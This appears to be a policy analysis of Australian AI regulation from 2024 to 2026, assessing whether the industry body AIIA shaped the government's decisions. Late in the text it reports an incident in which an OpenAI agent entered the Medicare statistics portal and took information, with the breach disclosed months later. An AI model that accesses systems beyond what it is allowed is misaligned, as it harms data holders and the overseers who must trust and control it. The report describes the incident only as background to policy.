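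Science & Technology Australia, which represents 138 scientific and technical organisations, raised similar concerns in its submission, *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024). It agreed with the AIIA that the principles were unclear without a list of high-risk uses, and that applying every guardrail to every general-purpose model could be "overreach". It also suggested lighter duties for smaller businesses. But it wanted to put all of this into an AI Act, with the list in a separate instrument that the government could update, and it called the other options "piecemeal". Since an Act can be narrow, the AIIA's concerns about scope were compatible with Option 3.

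Science & Technology Australia also proposed an AI agency that would regulate AI while promoting research and industry. Like the AIIA's proposed body with "twin national goals", this agency may hesitate to restrict an industry whose growth it is responsible for.

Two other groups supported an AI Act. *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024), from the communications consumer body ACCAN, described Option 3 as a default baseline to which sectors could add their own rules. *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), from the think tank Per Capita, called for an AI Commissioner and a list of high-risk uses.

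### International alignment, and how foreign rules have changed

Although the AIIA opposed an EU-style Act, it asked for "global interoperability" in conformity assessments. The checks under Guardrail 10 would be compatible with those of the EU and Canada, with ISO/IEC 42001 and with the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards agency. A company could then reuse much of its evidence in several countries. The two positions are consistent because a regulator can accept a foreign test report without adopting the foreign law.

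It would be harder in practice. The EU reference was to a law and the Canadian one to a bill, while ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework are voluntary guides to managing risk, so following them does not show that a product meets the EU's requirements. The AIIA's narrower definition of high risk would also limit the savings. If recruitment software fell outside the Australian rules, an Australian developer would have no local assessment to reuse when selling it in Europe.

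Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025, when the Canadian Parliament was prorogued without passing it. The Australian department had used the bill as its model for Option 3, and several supporters of an Act had cited it. Colorado's AI Act, which the AIIA had cited as a precedent for exempting cybersecurity tools, was due to start in February 2026, but in August 2025 the state's legislature postponed it to the end of June 2026.

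The EU kept its Act and delayed part of it. Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 or August 2027, according to a European Commission document on the original timetable. The European Parliament voted for the Digital Omnibus on 16 June 2026, according to a Council of the European Union note. Under the Omnibus, the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay for recruitment software is 16 months.

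The delay was partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. This supports the AIIA's warning about imposing detailed duties before the standards exist, but it is also a problem for the AIIA's own plan, which would have relied on standards even more heavily. The postponement did not affect the EU's bans or its rules for general-purpose models, which were already in force.

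The voluntary references have been more stable. ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework both remain in use, although the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended in July 2025 removing mentions of misinformation, diversity and climate change from the NIST framework.

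## What the government did, and how much the submission mattered

In December 2025 the Australian government decided against an AI Act, as the AIIA had wanted. It also dropped the guardrails and the framework law, which the AIIA had supported in some form. The AIIA's influence on that decision is unproven. Within a year the government changed course and promised binding rules for companies that build the most advanced AI.

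### From the consultation to the National AI Plan

The consultation closed on 4 October 2024, the date on the AIIA's submission. By 17 October the government had published 275 submissions, according to *Taking responsibility*, a commentary from the law firm MinterEllison (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024). In November the Senate committee that had taken evidence from the AIIA recommended dedicated, economy-wide legislation for high-risk uses of AI, in line with Option 3.

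Labor won the May 2025 election, and Tim Ayres became industry minister, replacing Ed Husic, who had released the proposals paper. In August the Productivity Commission, an independent body that advises the government on economic policy, recommended in an interim report that the government pause the mandatory guardrails until it had reviewed the gaps in existing law. The commission regarded AI-specific regulation as a last resort.

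Ayres and the assistant minister for technology, Andrew Charlton, launched the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025) on 2 December. The plan relied on "strong existing, largely technology-neutral legal frameworks" and left each regulator responsible for AI in its own field. The government promised targeted changes where particular harms required them, and listed work already under way on privacy, copyright, medical software and sexual deepfakes. It also cited a Treasury review that found consumer law protects buyers of AI products as strongly as buyers of other goods.

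The main new institution was an AI Safety Institute, which would test models and advise ministers and regulators. The government offered businesses voluntary guidance with six "essential practices". MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan* describes this as a light-touch approach, seemingly designed to speed up investment and innovation.

A journalist at the launch asked Ayres whether existing law could cope with such a fast-moving technology now that the guardrails were "effectively removed". Ayres replied that the government's National AI Centre had issued guardrails for business, though not mandatory ones. His main reason for the decision was that "Australian law applies now to all of these technologies", according to the Minister for Industry and Innovation's transcript, *Doorstop to announce the National Artificial Intelligence Plan, Sydney*. He wanted agencies to have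 clear responsibility for enforcing existing laws.

This is a reasonable argument against giving two regulators the same job. But it doesn't address the department's 2024 finding that many of those laws do not cover developers and apply only after someone has been harmed. The ADM+S Centre's *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, by researchers who study automated decision-making, makes the same criticism. In the CV scanner example, discrimination law would still apply to the retailer, but the software company would have no new duty to test its product before selling it.

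### What the AIIA got

The government described the plan as "a starting point", so the outcome in the table is the position as of December 2025 and may change.

| AIIA's request, October 2024 | Government's decision, December 2025 | Did they match? |
|---|---|---|
| No standalone AI Act | No AI Act | Yes |
| A narrow framework law under Option 2 | Existing laws, with targeted changes | No |
| Common requirements for testing, transparency and accountability | Voluntary guidance | Only in part |
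| A narrower definition of high-risk AI | No general legal category of high-risk AI | The question lapsed |
| No compulsory third-party audits | No general duty to audit AI | Yes, because the guardrails lapsed |
| A regulatory body or mechanism | An institute that tests and advises but does not regulate | In part |
| Compatibility with international standards | A promise to align with them | Largely |

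The government's approach is closest to Option 1 but weaker, because the plan did not commit the government to adding the guardrails to any existing law. All three options would have made the guardrails binding in some form, so the result was lighter regulation than anything in the proposals paper or what the AIIA had requested.

In September 2024 the AIIA called for swift enactment of the guardrails, when it could have welcomed the voluntary standard published the same day and said nothing about binding rules. This suggests that it wanted legislation. It may still have preferred no new law and offered Option 2 as a compromise, since lobby groups often ask for a tolerable version of a policy they don't expect to stop. If it meant what it said, it got the outcome it wanted on Option 3 but not on the framework.

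The AIIA had wanted mandatory guardrails partly to give companies certainty, and the decision also left that concern unresolved. In the plan, the government acknowledged that businesses often did not know who would be liable when they adopted AI, and that this could slow adoption. Its remedy was to explain how existing laws applied.

### Testing the claim of influence

Influence here means that the government would have decided differently, or later, if the AIIA had not made its case. It is weak evidence of influence that the government did what the AIIA asked, because a government can agree with a lobby group for its own reasons. It also helps to ask whether the AIIA's view came first, whether it was distinctive, and whether any decision-maker credited it.

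The government did not need the AIIA to suggest relying on existing laws. The AIIA argued in May 2024 that existing law was technology-neutral, but it was citing lawyers who had already made the point. The department's Option 1, published a month before the AIIA's October submission, also started from existing laws.

The AIIA may have had an earlier chance to influence the guardrails through the government's expert group, which had "delivered" the proposal, according to the AIIA's September 2024 release. If the AIIA took part in that group, as it said, its strongest claim to influence is that it helped create the guardrails, which the government later abandoned.

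The AIIA's general position was not unusual. The Productivity Commission and Ai Group, which represents employers, made similar submissions in 2024. Ideas that few others had proposed, such as the test of imminent harm or the exemption for cybersecurity tools, would be better evidence of the AIIA's influence, but the plan's chapter on safety adopts neither. Like the AIIA, the chapter uses the phrase "technology-neutral", but lawyers and officials use it so widely that it cannot be traced to the AIIA.

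Ayres did not mention the AIIA at the launch, and the plan's explanation of the regulatory approach does not credit it. One journalist suggested that the government had removed the guardrails partly to give industry "a little bit more leverage and leeway". Ayres neither accepted nor disputed this, and returned to his point about existing law. Even if the journalist was right, "industry" includes many organisations besides the AIIA.

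The submission could still have influenced the decision. Ministers rarely name the lobbyists who persuaded them, and the submission may have added to a general impression that technology companies would resist Option 3. A departmental briefing that relied on the AIIA's arguments, or a record of a meeting shortly before the decision, would be much better evidence of influence than the resemblance between the two documents.

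### Other explanations for the decision

The Productivity Commission is a more plausible influence than the AIIA. The commission is an official government adviser, and it published its recommendation four months before the plan, whereas the AIIA's submission came 14 months before. The commission's recommendation was also closer to what the government did. The government stopped work on general guardrails and continued to assess existing laws, roughly the order the commission had recommended, although the commission had asked for a pause, not a permanent end.

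Judging from the timing, the change of minister probably made the reversal easier, since Ayres had not launched the guardrails and had less to lose by dropping them. But Husic might have faced the same pressure from the commission and from colleagues who wanted faster economic growth.

Another possible explanation is that the government wanted to attract investment in data centres. The University of Melbourne's *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?* treats this as the plan's primary goal, which would explain why the government avoided big legal changes. The plan partly supports this reading. The government reported that data centre projects companies announced between 2023 and 2025 could grow to more than A$100 billion, and it wanted clear and stable conditions for investors.

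The link between data centres and the guardrails is indirect, because a company that only houses computers would not usually develop or deploy a high-risk AI system. But some of the largest investors in data centres also build AI models, and might take an AI Act as a sign of how Australia would treat them. The government could also point out that Canada's bill had lapsed and that the European Commission had just proposed delaying part of the EU's AI Act.

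The commission's advice and the government's interest in investment seem the best-supported explanations, and they reinforce each other. The AIIA's submission was part of the same body of business opinion, but there is little reason to think it had a separate influence.

### The turn of 2026

The government still held to its plan when it answered the Senate committee's report on 1 April 2026. It repeated that existing laws would remain the foundation and stated that the AI Safety Institute "will not be a regulator" (Australian Government, 2026). It had given the institute A$29.8 million over four years.

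In mid-July Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that the government would legislate national standards for AI. A new Office of AI in the prime minister's department would draft them, and the government expected to introduce the legislation in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. The standards would include rules on data centres' energy use and would require AI firms to compensate Australian creatives.

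Business groups responded cautiously. Bran Black, chief executive of the Business Council of Australia, warned that the government "can't be too prescriptive" (Pollock, 2026, *Industry cautiously supportive of govt's new Office of AI*). He put the cost of regulation at about A$160 billion a year, a figure that covers all regulation in Australia, not AI rules specifically. Microsoft's regional president, Jane Livesey, was more enthusiastic and supported a single national framework.

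The Medicare breach could not have prompted the July announcement. OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare statistics portal on 18 June, but the company did not tell the government until September, by which time the government had already decided to legislate. The breach seems to be why the legislation later gained a strong safety component.

Albanese called the breach "completely unacceptable" but described its direct implications as minor. The portal was a public-facing statistics website, and the information the agent took has since been made public, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). OpenAI apologised for both the breach and its slow response.

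Parliament had set up a committee on AI in August, with members from both major parties. In October the committee wrote to Albanese with early advice. It wanted independent experts placed inside leading AI companies. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training models in Australia. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) also reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

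Government agencies made 18 recommendations in a separate rapid review. One was to consider making AI companies report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions. The agencies also suggested a criminal offence of "failure to prevent" harm, which would apply if a company's model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it.

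The government published the recommendations on 10 November and accepted all of them. Some are only for agencies to consider a change, so accepting them does not commit the government to creating a new offence. Albanese suggested that the government withheld the full review for national security reasons.

On the same day, Albanese announced mandatory protections and a regulator to enforce them. Companies that develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, would have to:

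- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- notify the government rapidly of incidents.

White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, adds that companies would have to make ongoing disclosures about their safety and security frameworks. The new regulator could impose "significant penalties", though the government has not said how large. The AI Safety Institute would assess the models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), so the regulator's role would be enforcement.

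Unions claimed some of the credit. In *Unions strongly welcome PM's AI safety regulator and regulation*, the ACTU, the national union federation, said it had campaigned for legislated protections and an empowered regulator since 2024. The outcome matches that request better than the 2025 plan matched the AIIA's. But their claim has a similar weakness, because unions had been asking for two years before the government agreed, and the breach happened during that time.

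### Does this amount to an AI Act?

Like Option 3, the planned law would be specifically about AI, bind developers directly, and have a dedicated regulator to enforce it. The duties announced in November are to be part of the AI standards legislation, so the government will presumably introduce them in early 2027 too.

The planned law is a statute about AI, but it is much narrower than the AI Act that the department described in 2024 and the AIIA opposed, because the November duties apply only to frontier AI companies. A small company that sells a CV scanner would have no new duties, and neither would the retailer that uses it.

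The new duties look better suited than the guardrails to a case like the Medicare breach, because they would require security controls during development and make companies report incidents to the government. The law would also apply to any frontier company that wanted to operate in Australia, which gives the government leverage over foreign developers. Enforcing it could still be difficult when a test is run on computers in the United States.

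The government will also need a workable definition of frontier AI. Its documents describe frontier models as the most sophisticated, at the cutting edge of current capability. That is too general for a company with the fifth-best model to tell whether the law applies to it. The AIIA complained in 2024 that companies could not tell which systems counted as high-risk, and the same complaint would apply here unless the bill is more precise.

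Parliament's committee delivered its final report in late November, with more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. The government could still widen the bill before introducing it.

### The AIIA's position since 2025

On 20 October 2025, six weeks before the National AI Plan, the AIIA (2025) welcomed a report called *Australia's AI Opportunities* and urged the government to act swiftly on the economic benefits of AI. It said Australia faced a "sliding doors" moment in the global race for AI, and wanted practical help for smaller firms to adopt, scale and export the technology. A year earlier it had used the same urgent language about the guardrails. The AIIA's priorities may have changed, but a release about an economic report would naturally focus on the economy, and the AIIA had already put adoption first in May 2024.

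It is unclear what the AIIA thought of the December 2025 plan or the regulator announced in November 2026, so it is also unclear whether its position has changed. Its 2024 submission is an uncertain guide to its views. The new duties are narrow, which fits the AIIA's wish to reserve regulation for serious risks, and the AIIA had asked for some kind of regulatory body. But the government now proposes to regulate frontier companies because of what their models can do, while the AIIA had argued that the risk of a general-purpose model depends on how people use it.

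Independent evaluation also conflicts with the AIIA's request that companies be free to rely on their own internal checks. The AIIA had objected that AI auditors lacked professional standards. A government institute avoids some of that problem, because companies would not be hiring their own auditors, but the institute still needs people who can do the work. After the November announcement, the chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where those people were in the plan and how anyone would know they were capable of the job.
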